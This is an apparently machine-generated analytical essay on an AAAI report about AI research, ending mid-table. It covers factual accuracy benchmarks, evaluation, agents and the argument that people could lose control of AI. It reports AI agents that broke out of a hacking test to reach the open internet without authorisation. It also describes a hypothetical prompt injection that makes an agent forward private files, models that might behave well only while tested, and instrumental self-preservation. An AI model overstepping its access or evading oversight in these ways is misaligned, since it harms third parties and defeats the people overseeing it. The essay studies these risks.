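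Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) produced the revised test, *SimpleQA Verified*. They found many near-duplicates in the original, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and cut the set to 1,000. Some of the official answers were also doubtful. OpenAI had estimated an error rate of about 3%. Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of the 1,218 questions then remaining (about 12%) when they reconciled conflicting sources. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and models are more likely to be marked wrong when the official answer is mistaken.

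The best models now answer around three-quarters of such questions correctly, so Kautz's "less than half" is out of date. According to Google DeepMind (2025), accuracy on the revised test rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A third-party table on Hugging Face lists a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 77.3%. These models answered without searching the web. Comparison with 2024 is reasonable because the original and revised tests seem about equally hard: on the combined score that Haas and colleagues use, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.1 on the original and 55.6 on the revision.

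LLM Stats, a site that collects results, lists even higher scores for the original test, including 97.1% for a DeepSeek model. Developers reported all 44 results on the list themselves, and nobody has verified them. The DeepSeek model probably had access to web search, in which case the test measured its ability to look things up.

In August 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that it now tells models that there is no penalty for a wrong answer and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". Under the old instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so the scores reflected willingness to guess as well as knowledge. The new scores are a fairer measure of knowledge, and Epoch has retired the old ones. But OpenAI designed SimpleQA to find out whether models "know what they know", and the test can no longer measure that if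 models are told to guess.

### Do better scores mean fewer falsehoods?

Another test shows that models still often give a wrong answer when they should say they don't know. AA-Omniscience measures a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining to answer, among those it fails to get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy also rose by 4 points, so it did not improve simply by refusing more often.

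People also ask questions that need longer answers, and Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short questions would be equally accurate on these. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions alone and as part of longer queries. A model's two answers often differed. For example, it might correctly state Einstein's birth date when asked for it, then get it wrong in an account of his life. One wrong answer also tended to make the next more likely to be wrong.

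Google DeepMind's broader FACTS tests cover questions about images, recall from memory, web search, and answers based on a supplied document. In December 2025, no model reached 70% overall. By March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 85.56% on search and 78.93% on recall. Search helps, as Kautz expected, but the model still did not correctly answer about one in seven search questions.

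Progress has been slower in at least one area. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker who guesses an invented name can publish a harmful package under it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned were invented. The rate for the best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, was 3.59%. The 2026 study did not test the most capable models of that year, which may do better.

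Refusals also complicate this result. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per reply, because it refused almost a third of the requests. A developer might prefer it if safety matters more to them than getting an answer.

The 60% of respondents who doubted that the problem would be solved soon have been right so far. Models contain much more factual knowledge than they did in 2024, but nobody has a general way to stop them from making up answers when they lack the facts.

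### Testing models and testing systems

In the evaluation chapter, Myers mainly criticizes researchers for testing models mostly with benchmarks, when people use whole systems in real settings. A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant needs to know whether doctors do better with it, whether they can tell when it is wrong, whether it leaks patient records and what it costs to run, and it can't learn any of this from a high score on medical exam questions.

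Benchmark scores can also be misleading. Test questions may end up in the training data, so a model can score well by remembering them. Developers may tune their models to a popular test without improving them elsewhere. Myers cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. She recommends supplementing benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

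Of those who answered, 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was impeding AI research and 8% disagreed, though the statement was worded as if the lack of rigour were a fact. Asked for the biggest challenge in evaluation, 40% named a lack of suitable methods, 26% the difficulty of seeing inside AI systems, and 18% cost and time. More effort alone would not address the largest group's concern, and 30% of respondents already spent more than 30% of their working time on evaluation.

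Only 58% expected organisations to be reluctant to deploy AI without better evaluation. Myers takes the gap between 75% and 58% as a sign of concern that companies were rushing AI into use. That is possible, but the second question asked respondents to predict what organisations would do. Someone who wasn't concerned could still expect companies to go ahead, because the tool is cheap and its mistakes are easy to fix.

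Testing has since moved closer to real work. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, tests models on projects meant to take several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. The firm also publishes the cost of each task, which was among the factors Myers wanted evaluators to consider. In September 2026, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the firm's main index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63.

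The new tests sometimes rank models differently. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about 90 points on AA-Briefcase but scored about 45 points lower on another test of office work, adapted by Artificial Analysis from OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. A company choosing between the two models would still have to try them on its own tasks, much as Myers advised. Most of these tests also don't involve the person who would use the system, so they can't show whether people and AI work better together.

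### Agents that act for people

Reliability matters more when a system can act. A person can check a chatbot's claim before relying on it, but an agent with access to a bank account may make a payment based on a false claim. Myers lists how to evaluate the safety of such agents as one of the field's unsolved problems.

Virginia Dignum and Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the agents chapter, point out that researchers have studied agents since the late 1980s and realised early on that agents working for different people would have conflicting goals. For example, a traveller whose agent buys a flight wants a lower price than the airline whose agent sells it. Researchers therefore developed ways for agents to negotiate, cooperate and share scarce resources, often using game theory, the mathematics of decisions among self-interested parties. Dignum and Wooldridge are unsure how much the companies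 now building agents from LLMs have learned from this work.

Respondents to the agents theme saw three main obstacles to combining LLMs with multi-agent systems: 59.88% cited a mismatch between an LLM's general knowledge and the needs of a specific system, 59.28% cited the difficulty of understanding how the models reach decisions, and 50.9% cited security. For example, an agent that can read web pages and send email might follow an instruction hidden in a page and forward private files to a stranger.

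Dignum and Wooldridge think dividing the work among separate agents could make a system more transparent. If one agent finds a supplier, another checks the budget and a third pays, their messages provide a record of where a mistake began. This partly answers Conitzer and Russell's question about responsibility, although the record would not explain why an agent's LLM made its choice. More agents also need more computing power and create more ways for things to go wrong. Respondents were divided on whether the benefits justified this. Just over half (51.5%) considered systems of several LLM agents essential for sustainable AI, while 42.33% rejected the claim that they add unnecessary complexity.

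## How does the report treat catastrophic risk?

The chapter on ethics and safety in AAAI's report includes a short argument that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Conitzer and Russell, the chapter's chairs, present it mainly as the concern of one research community. They don't estimate how likely this is or recommend a policy, and the survey answers in their chapter don't cover it. In AI Impacts' latest survey, however, about half of the researchers who answered put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more.

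### Harm on the scale of humanity

Conitzer and Russell mention several ways AI could harm society as a whole. Machines better than people at everything could cause pervasive unemployment and leave people without a purpose, which might end in "systemic collapse". AI could help someone design dangerous compounds, and armies already use autonomous weapons.

Each of these harms would come from a malicious person, a government at war or an economy that failed to adapt. Conitzer and Russell say the most prominent concern is a danger from the machines themselves. They quote the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951, "We should have to expect the machines to take control." In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) described the problem as how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us".

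### The argument for loss of control

The argument takes up only a few sentences of the chapter. It has five steps:

1. AI systems become more capable than people.
2. People find it hard to specify objectives correctly.
3. AI systems therefore end up with aims that conflict with ours.
4. Almost any aim gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources.
5. People can't stop it.

The 76% of respondents who doubted that scaling would produce AGI could still accept that machines will surpass people one day, because the argument doesn't depend on a date or a method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That date is uncertain, because the forecast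 moved to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing.

A better objection to this step is that capability isn't a single scale. AI systems are already far better than people at some things and worse at others, so they may never surpass us "across the board", as Conitzer and Russell put it. The usual reply is that a system much better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning could be very hard to control even if it was worse at other things.

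Conitzer and Russell call the difficulty of specifying objectives the "King Midas problem". In the Greek myth, Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food did too. A recommender system that manipulates its users to get more clicks is a mild modern example. Critics answer that developers no longer have to write an objective as a formula. An LLM learns from a vast amount of human writing and can usually tell that a hospital manager who asks for a shorter waiting list doesn't want staff to turn sick people away.

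That is a serious objection to older versions of the argument, which tended to imagine a machine that took instructions literally. But a system can know what people want without being disposed to do it, just as a con artist can know what his victim wants. Training has to produce the right aims as well as the right knowledge, and Conitzer and Russell consider today's methods for this brittle.

Many AI researchers agree that the problem is real. AI Impacts showed some of its respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". According to Grace and colleagues, 54% of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

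Conitzer and Russell describe misaligned aims as "very likely", but the difficulty of specifying objectives doesn't establish that on its own. Most software has faults, yet developers fix many of the worst ones before anyone gets hurt, and many misunderstandings are harmless.

Defenders of the argument reply that the same mistake does more harm as a system becomes more capable. Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise sales but forgets to tell it to obey the law. A weak system writes pushy emails, while a much more capable one might discover that bribery works better. Testing might not reveal the fault, because a system that could recognise the test might behave well until it was over.

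### Is self-preservation a logical necessity?

Staying switched on and acquiring money, computing power and access to networks would help an AI system achieve most goals. Researchers call these aims instrumental goals, because a system would pursue them as a means to other goals. A robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would still have a reason to avoid being switched off on the way, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off.

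Self-preservation makes sense as a goal only for a system that can plan about the world it runs in, including the possibility that someone will switch it off. Conitzer and Russell therefore overstate the case when they call such goals "logical necessities for pursuing almost any objective". A chess program pursues its objective very effectively but does nothing to stop its owner from closing the window, because its plans cover only moves on the board.

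Even then, whether a machine resists being switched off depends on its design. Russell and colleagues at Berkeley studied a simple model in which a machine can take an action, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a person who knows whether the action is good, the person will allow it only if it is, so deferring is worth 6 points on average (0.6 × 10). A machine designed to help people but uncertain about what they want therefore has a reason to let them switch it off.

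The result changes if the machine is certain that the action is good. The machine then gains nothing by deferring, and if the person sometimes makes mistakes, it does better to disable the switch. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to give an LLM the kind of uncertainty this result depends on, so the result is more of a research direction than a solution. It does show that whether a machine tries to preserve itself depends on its design.

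It would be dangerous enough if many capable systems tended to seek resources and avoid shutdown, so the argument doesn't need this behavior to be logically necessary. But researchers seem less sure of this tendency than of other worrying traits. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

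### Could people stop it?

Conitzer and Russell say least about the final step, that people "would be unable to prevent" AI systems from pursuing misaligned aims. People have many ways to try, such as limiting what a system can access, monitoring it, using other AI systems to check its work, or turning off the computers it runs on.

Several critics in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* focus on this step. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are too vague to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks people underestimate the physical obstacles. He argues that it is hard to turn a design for a biological weapon into a working weapon, because laboratory work depends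 on many delicate steps and usually fails.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a sufficiently intelligent system could trick people into doing the physical work. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that it might use automated laboratories. Those who expect AI to win often compare the situation to a chess game against a grandmaster, in which a beginner can predict defeat but not a single move. The comparison is only partly convincing, because chess players start with equal pieces, while people would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the AI system itself.

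People might give some of that control away, though. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people were handing "more and more power" to AI as it automated the economy. If a country's hospitals, banks and army all depended on AI, switching it off might do so much damage that no government would dare. This route requires no weapon, so Xing's objection doesn't apply to it.

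The five steps also lead to a different result, in which people can't correct or stop AI systems but aren't necessarily dead. Whether the systems would then kill people, ignore them or look after them badly depends on the systems' aims, so showing that people would go extinct requires a further argument, which the chapter doesn't give.

Someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. A person who gave each of the five steps a 63% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 10% chance (0.63 to the fifth power). That person would expect a good outcome but still have reason to worry a great deal about a bad one.

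### One community's concern

Conitzer and Russell present the argument in the historical part of their chapter as the view of the community that thought about the long term, which makes it sound like a neutral account of someone else's opinion.

The report's wording is less neutral in places. The report calls machines taking control the "obvious consequence" of making them more capable than humans, and it calls the difficulty of specifying objectives "well-known". It presents the claim about logical necessities as fact. Russell has made the same case for years, so the chapter probably reflects his view here, but it isn't evidence that the other panel members agreed.

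The argument is also absent from the chapter's list of main takeaways, so an official who read only those would not learn that the chapter discusses the end of humanity. According to the list, ethical and safety risks are urgent and society lacks the technical and regulatory means to address them, but the threats it names are AI-driven cybercrime and autonomous weapons.

Conitzer and Russell judge that it would be wrong to build AI with "a significant chance of wiping out humanity", but they don't specify what chance is significant. Most people would probably refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, even though a crash would kill only those on board. If a 1% risk to everyone is significant, many AI researchers already estimate the risk from AI to be well above that level.

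Those researchers need not consider their own work wrong, because their estimates are for future AI as a whole, while Conitzer and Russell's sentence is about building a particular kind of system. A developer could accept the principle and still insist that the next model is not nearly dangerous enough for it to apply. Settling that dispute with critics would require an agreed threshold and a way to estimate the risk of a single model, and the chapter offers neither.

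The report's discussion of catastrophic risk makes no policy demands. Conitzer and Russell cite the 2023 pause letter as evidence that leading academics had become more willing to speak about the future, but they don't repeat its demands. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories did not pause quickly, and for safety protocols that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Russell had supported regulation elsewhere, telling the Senate in 2023 that it had "a huge role to play". He and Conitzer may have thought that a study of research directions was the wrong place for demands on legislators.

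The lack of any probability is a bigger problem for such a study. A funding agency would spend very different amounts on a one-in-ten risk and a one-in-a-million risk. Many careful people decline to choose a number, but Conitzer and Russell could still have reported the range of estimates other researchers had published.

None of the AAAI survey answers in the ethics chapter concern extinction or loss of control, and neither do the AGI results that journalists reported. The closest result is opposition to halting AGI research, but a respondent could oppose a halt without thinking the risk is small.

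### Surveys that did ask

In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways, partly to find out how much the wording mattered. Nearly all respondents estimated the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most were also randomly assigned one of three more direct questions.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Number who answered | Gave at least 10% |
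|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The two middle answers seem inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet slightly more people gave it at least a 10% chance than gave that chance to extinction from AI advances overall. With groups of this size, the difference could be chance. It could also arise because people find a specific story easier to imagine than a general category. This is a well-known weakness of human judgement and a reason not to treat these numbers as measurements.

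Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024, while AAAI's panel was at work. It had invited people who had published at six leading venues, including AAAI's own conference, so the two surveys drew on overlapping groups of researchers at about the same time. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

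The median doubled from 5% a year earlier to 10%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. In 2023, 47% had already answered at least 10% to the general question. The average across the three 2023 versions, weighted by number of answers, is also about 47%, so the share answering at least 10% rose by only about four or five percentage points.

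This survey has some of the same weaknesses as AAAI's. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

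Some insiders at those companies are at least as worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, called 10% over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate" but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Both claims are more alarming than a 10% answer to AI Impacts' general question, which had no deadline and also covered outcomes in which people survived but were disempowered.

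Other groups have given much lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. That study covered only extinction, which explains part of the difference from AI Impacts' results, but probably not all of it.

### A probability is not a priority

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, challenges AI Impacts most directly. The researchers surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024 and asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

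O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts' approach undermines the value of its findings. In their view, asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The criticism of forecasting is fair, and Grace and colleagues warn that experts in AI are not experts in prediction. But a question that allows only one worry also hides how seriously people take their second or third.

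The 3.4% figure for existential risk is a low estimate of how many researchers worried most about something close to the argument in AAAI's report, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, the three add up to 8.4%, nearly as many as misinformation. Merging categories could also enlarge the other worries, so this total doesn't put loss of control at the top.

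The two surveys would be compatible even without this adjustment. A researcher might think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the distant future and still worry more about fake videos in next month's election, because such videos are already being made and she knows what to do about them. AI Impacts' 2023 results contain both attitudes. Of those who rated a list of future scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. Misinformation was also the top ethical challenge in AAAI's survey. Respondents to the two surveys may have had similar views about extinction, but AAAI has published no answers that would confirm this.

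The doubts about AGI are compatible with these results too. The 76% of AAAI respondents who expressed them were judging whether scaling current approaches would produce AGI, while AI Impacts' general question covered future advances in AI by any method. A researcher who thought AGI needed two more breakthroughs could consistently answer "unlikely" to AAAI and "10%" to AI Impacts.

Expectations about AGI do affect how much people worry about it, however. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. If AI's progress since 2024 has convinced more researchers that AGI is coming, worry about losing control of it has probably grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It reports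 on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain.

### Warning signs and the incidents of 2026

Conitzer and Russell ask what might be early warning signs that AI systems are "escaping human control", but they don't suggest an answer. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in an account of an expert discussion of AGI risk, describes loss of control as misaligned aims that are hard to detect or interrupt. Detection and interruption are separate problems, and the events of summer 2026 illustrate the difference.

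In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The Los Angeles Times reports that 700 took part in the attack.

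The incident is good evidence that capable agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers never authorised, and that this can harm people outside the company. It also fits the claim about instrumental goals fairly well. Internet access is useful for many tasks, and the agents worked to get it although nobody had told them to. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, which doesn't suggest that they wanted power or survival for its own sake. The AAAI report's argument doesn't require that motive, because a system that seeks access only to get a better score can still do a lot of damage.

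People did not fully lose control, because OpenAI successfully contained the agents once it knew what they were doing. This is only partly reassuring, because detection failed and nobody can interrupt something they haven't noticed. A more capable system might also be better at avoiding notice.

The incident is also limited evidence about AI in ordinary use, because the agents were taking a test of hacking ability and so had more reason to hack than an office assistant would. The disclosures don't show how common such behaviour is, since companies have published the cases they found and chose to report, without a count of the times agents stayed within their limits. More disclosures could mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are running more of them, or that staff are looking harder.

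Experts still disagree about how much to infer. In September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Khlaaf would presumably ask what observation could show that Christiano was wrong.

Agreed warning signs would help with that. Researchers could decide in advance to track how long unauthorised behaviour continues before anyone notices, whether agents try to hide it, and whether it returns in new models after developers have trained it out of old ones. The case for worrying about loss of control would look weaker if those measures improved as models became more capable, but sceptics would have a specific reason to change their minds if the measures got worse despite serious efforts to fix the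 behaviour. Experts in a discussion described by the Federation of American Scientists also wanted evaluators to track capabilities such as working alone for long periods and automating AI research, because ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to strategic risk. A system with those abilities could be dangerous even if it had behaved perfectly so far.

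## What had AAAI said about AI risk before?

AAAI does not appear to have taken an official position on whether people could lose control of AI. It has published the opinions of two presidential panels, authors in its magazine and its past presidents, and these opinions changed a great deal over 16 years. The 2009 panel doubted that people would lose control on a large scale and wanted scientists to reassure the public. The 2025 report includes an argument that machines more capable than humans would take control.

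### The panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures while he was AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. At least five of its 25 members (Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Mackworth and Stone) also sat on the 2025 panel.

Public anxiety was one reason for the study, according to AAAI's description of it. The statistician I. J. Good had written about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had predicted a "singularity", after which machine intelligence would change the world in ways no one could foresee. Films had made the idea of rebellious machines familiar to the general public. Horvitz asked the panel to separate myths from "potential realities", and to consider whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems.

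The members split into three groups and talked by email and phone for several months. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of progress and on control, Milind Tambe the group on disruptive advances, and David Waltz the group on ethics and law. Nineteen members then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, and Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly for that association. But they thought the two situations differed. The biologists had an urgent problem and had recently stopped some of their research because of it, while AI had advanced gradually, at a pace many AI scientists found disappointing.

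### What the interim report said

In the interim report AAAI released in August 2009, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and classify the forms it might take. They expected this work to show how likely and how dangerous such an event would be.

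The group on control also suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. This fits poorly with the call for research, because if researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could judge its likelihood, it was too early to assure the public that the likelihood was low. Horvitz and Selman did not say why the scientists felt comfortable. Readers can infer only one reason, the slow pace of progress, which would delay a danger but not rule it out.

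The panel showed more foresight about near-term problems. Members worried that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to make malware that could learn about its victims over a long period and then act in secret. They knew of no such case but recommended research on defences before one occurred. They also wanted machines to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and to hand control back to people smoothly.

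The group on ethics and law discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly and unforeseen, and what would happen when machines appeared to care about people without having feelings. Conitzer and Russell returned to both subjects in 2025, when companies were already selling such systems.

### The missing final report

Horvitz and Selman called their text an interim report and said the final one had not yet come out. A 2012 reprint in a book on the singularity contained the same remark. In June 2026, AAAI's page on the panel still linked only to the interim report and to slides from a 2009 briefing, so the panel seems never to have published a final report. Its best-known conclusions come from a short summary by its two chairs, which includes neither a vote nor the names of members who disagreed.

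The 2012 book also printed two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the panel's views reflected frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He believed one might come fairly soon, possibly with help from neuroscience, and named "deep machine learning" as one promising field. He warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was friendlier, agreeing with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important. He thought people would join the work on the singularity "mostly for happy reasons".

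Arel's example was a good one, because that same year Geoffrey Hinton and two students built a neural network that learned to recognise common objects in photographs. The New York Times (2023) credits their work with leading to systems such as ChatGPT. The panel could hardly have predicted this in 2009, but its confidence depended on progress staying slow.

### The 2015 research priorities

The next important text was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in the winter 2015 issue of AAAI's *AI Magazine*. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) presented it as a "natural continuation" of the 2008–09 panel and similar projects. It grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and was the basis for an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatures. Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Rossi all gave feedback on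 the draft, but AAAI did not adopt the article as policy by printing it.

Russell and colleagues wrote that few people could be very confident that the chance of achieving human-level AI was negligible, because experts had been badly wrong before. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and colleagues did not argue that human-level AI was close or that a catastrophe was likely. A modest investment in safety research is justified if the chance of trouble is too large to ignore, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire.

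This is a good argument for spending something, but it doesn't show how much. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and what they cost to rebuild, so they can set a premium. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. The argument also can't justify a halt to research, which would cost far more than a modest premium.

The article divides the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification** is proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
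- **Validity** is making sure that a system which meets those requirements doesn't also do something unwanted.
- **Security** is preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** is keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

A proof of safety shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still be harmful if the assumptions don't hold in the real world or the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to pick up as much dirt as possible, instead of keeping the floor clean, can empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again.

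Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself. Ideally, such a system would prove that each new version was safe before switching to it. But because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't straightforwardly prove that another system of similar strength is reliable. Russell and colleagues did not know whether researchers could overcome this problem.

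On control, Russell and his co-authors explained in 2015 why a system might avoid being switched off or try to acquire resources, as Conitzer and Russell did again in 2025. But the 2015 authors also asked researchers to find out under what conditions this would happen, and thought it feasible to work on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist correction or shutdown. Their treatment is more careful than the 2025 chapter's, which refers to "logical necessities".

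Russell and colleagues were less careful with the 2009 report. In the passage on control, they quoted the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, but replaced the words in between with an ellipsis. The omitted words included the panel's scepticism about loss of control. They may have cut this only for brevity, but readers of the article would not learn that the panel had doubted the danger under discussion.

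AAAI's leaders were still mostly concerned with nearer-term problems. While Dietterich was president, he and Horvitz wrote an article calling for research on cyberattacks, programming errors, unintended behaviour and economic effects. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here’s what researchers are doing*, a summary of their article, adds public fear to the list of risks. AAAI had also recently announced a committee on AI's impact and ethical issues, without taking a position on loss of control.

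### Three public statements in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter was much more alarming than its 2015 letter. Bloomberg Law's *Rosy AI Outlook Takes Dark Shift* (2023) describes the documents from Puerto Rico as mostly upbeat. The pause letter's signatories wrote that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The Future of Life Institute dates the letter 22 March 2023, though Bloomberg Law reports that it came out on 29 March.

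Besides the six-month pause on training, the signatories wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. They said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute listed Selman, "past president of AAAI", among the most prominent signatories, along with Russell and Bengio. Stone signed too, according to KVPR's *An open letter signed by tech leaders, researchers proposes delaying AI development* (2023). Selman and Stone had both served on the 2008–09 panel, Selman as co-chair.

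Nineteen current and former leaders of AAAI then published a letter of their own. The letter is undated, but The New York Times reported that it came out several days after the pause letter, which would mean early April. Eighteen of the nineteen were current or former presidents, including everyone who had held the post since 1999, and the other was the president-elect. All eight AAAI presidents who later sat on the 2025 panel signed it.

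This letter covered both the benefits and the risks of AI, although The New York Times described it as a warning about the risks. The signatories wanted to offer a "balanced perspective", and they began with AI's uses in cancer screening, weather forecasting and finding the structure of proteins. The risks they listed were errors, bias, loss of privacy, help for "bad actors" and effects on jobs. They did not mention loss of control, extinction, the pause letter or its proposal.

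They asked governments to pay for research on large models, encourage good risk assessment, regulate applications and prevent criminal uses. They asked companies to be open about their safety work and give university researchers access to their models. These requests are sensible, although several would also benefit the academics making them.

The largest practical difference from the pause letter is when governments would step in. Rules on applications take effect when somebody uses a system for a purpose such as lending or medicine, while a pause on training would stop a more powerful system from being built. Rules on applications are enough if the main danger is a biased loan decision, but they would do little about a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

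On 30 May 2023 hundreds of experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The centre, a nonprofit, kept the text short so that people who disagreed about other matters could still sign, which meant leaving out how extinction might happen and what anyone should do about it. The signatories included Horvitz, Russell, Norvig and Bengio.

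| Text | Is loss of control a credible danger? | Who should act? | What should researchers do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report (2009) | The panel was sceptical | Mainly AI researchers | Study how to verify complex systems, define "intelligence explosion", and reassure the public |
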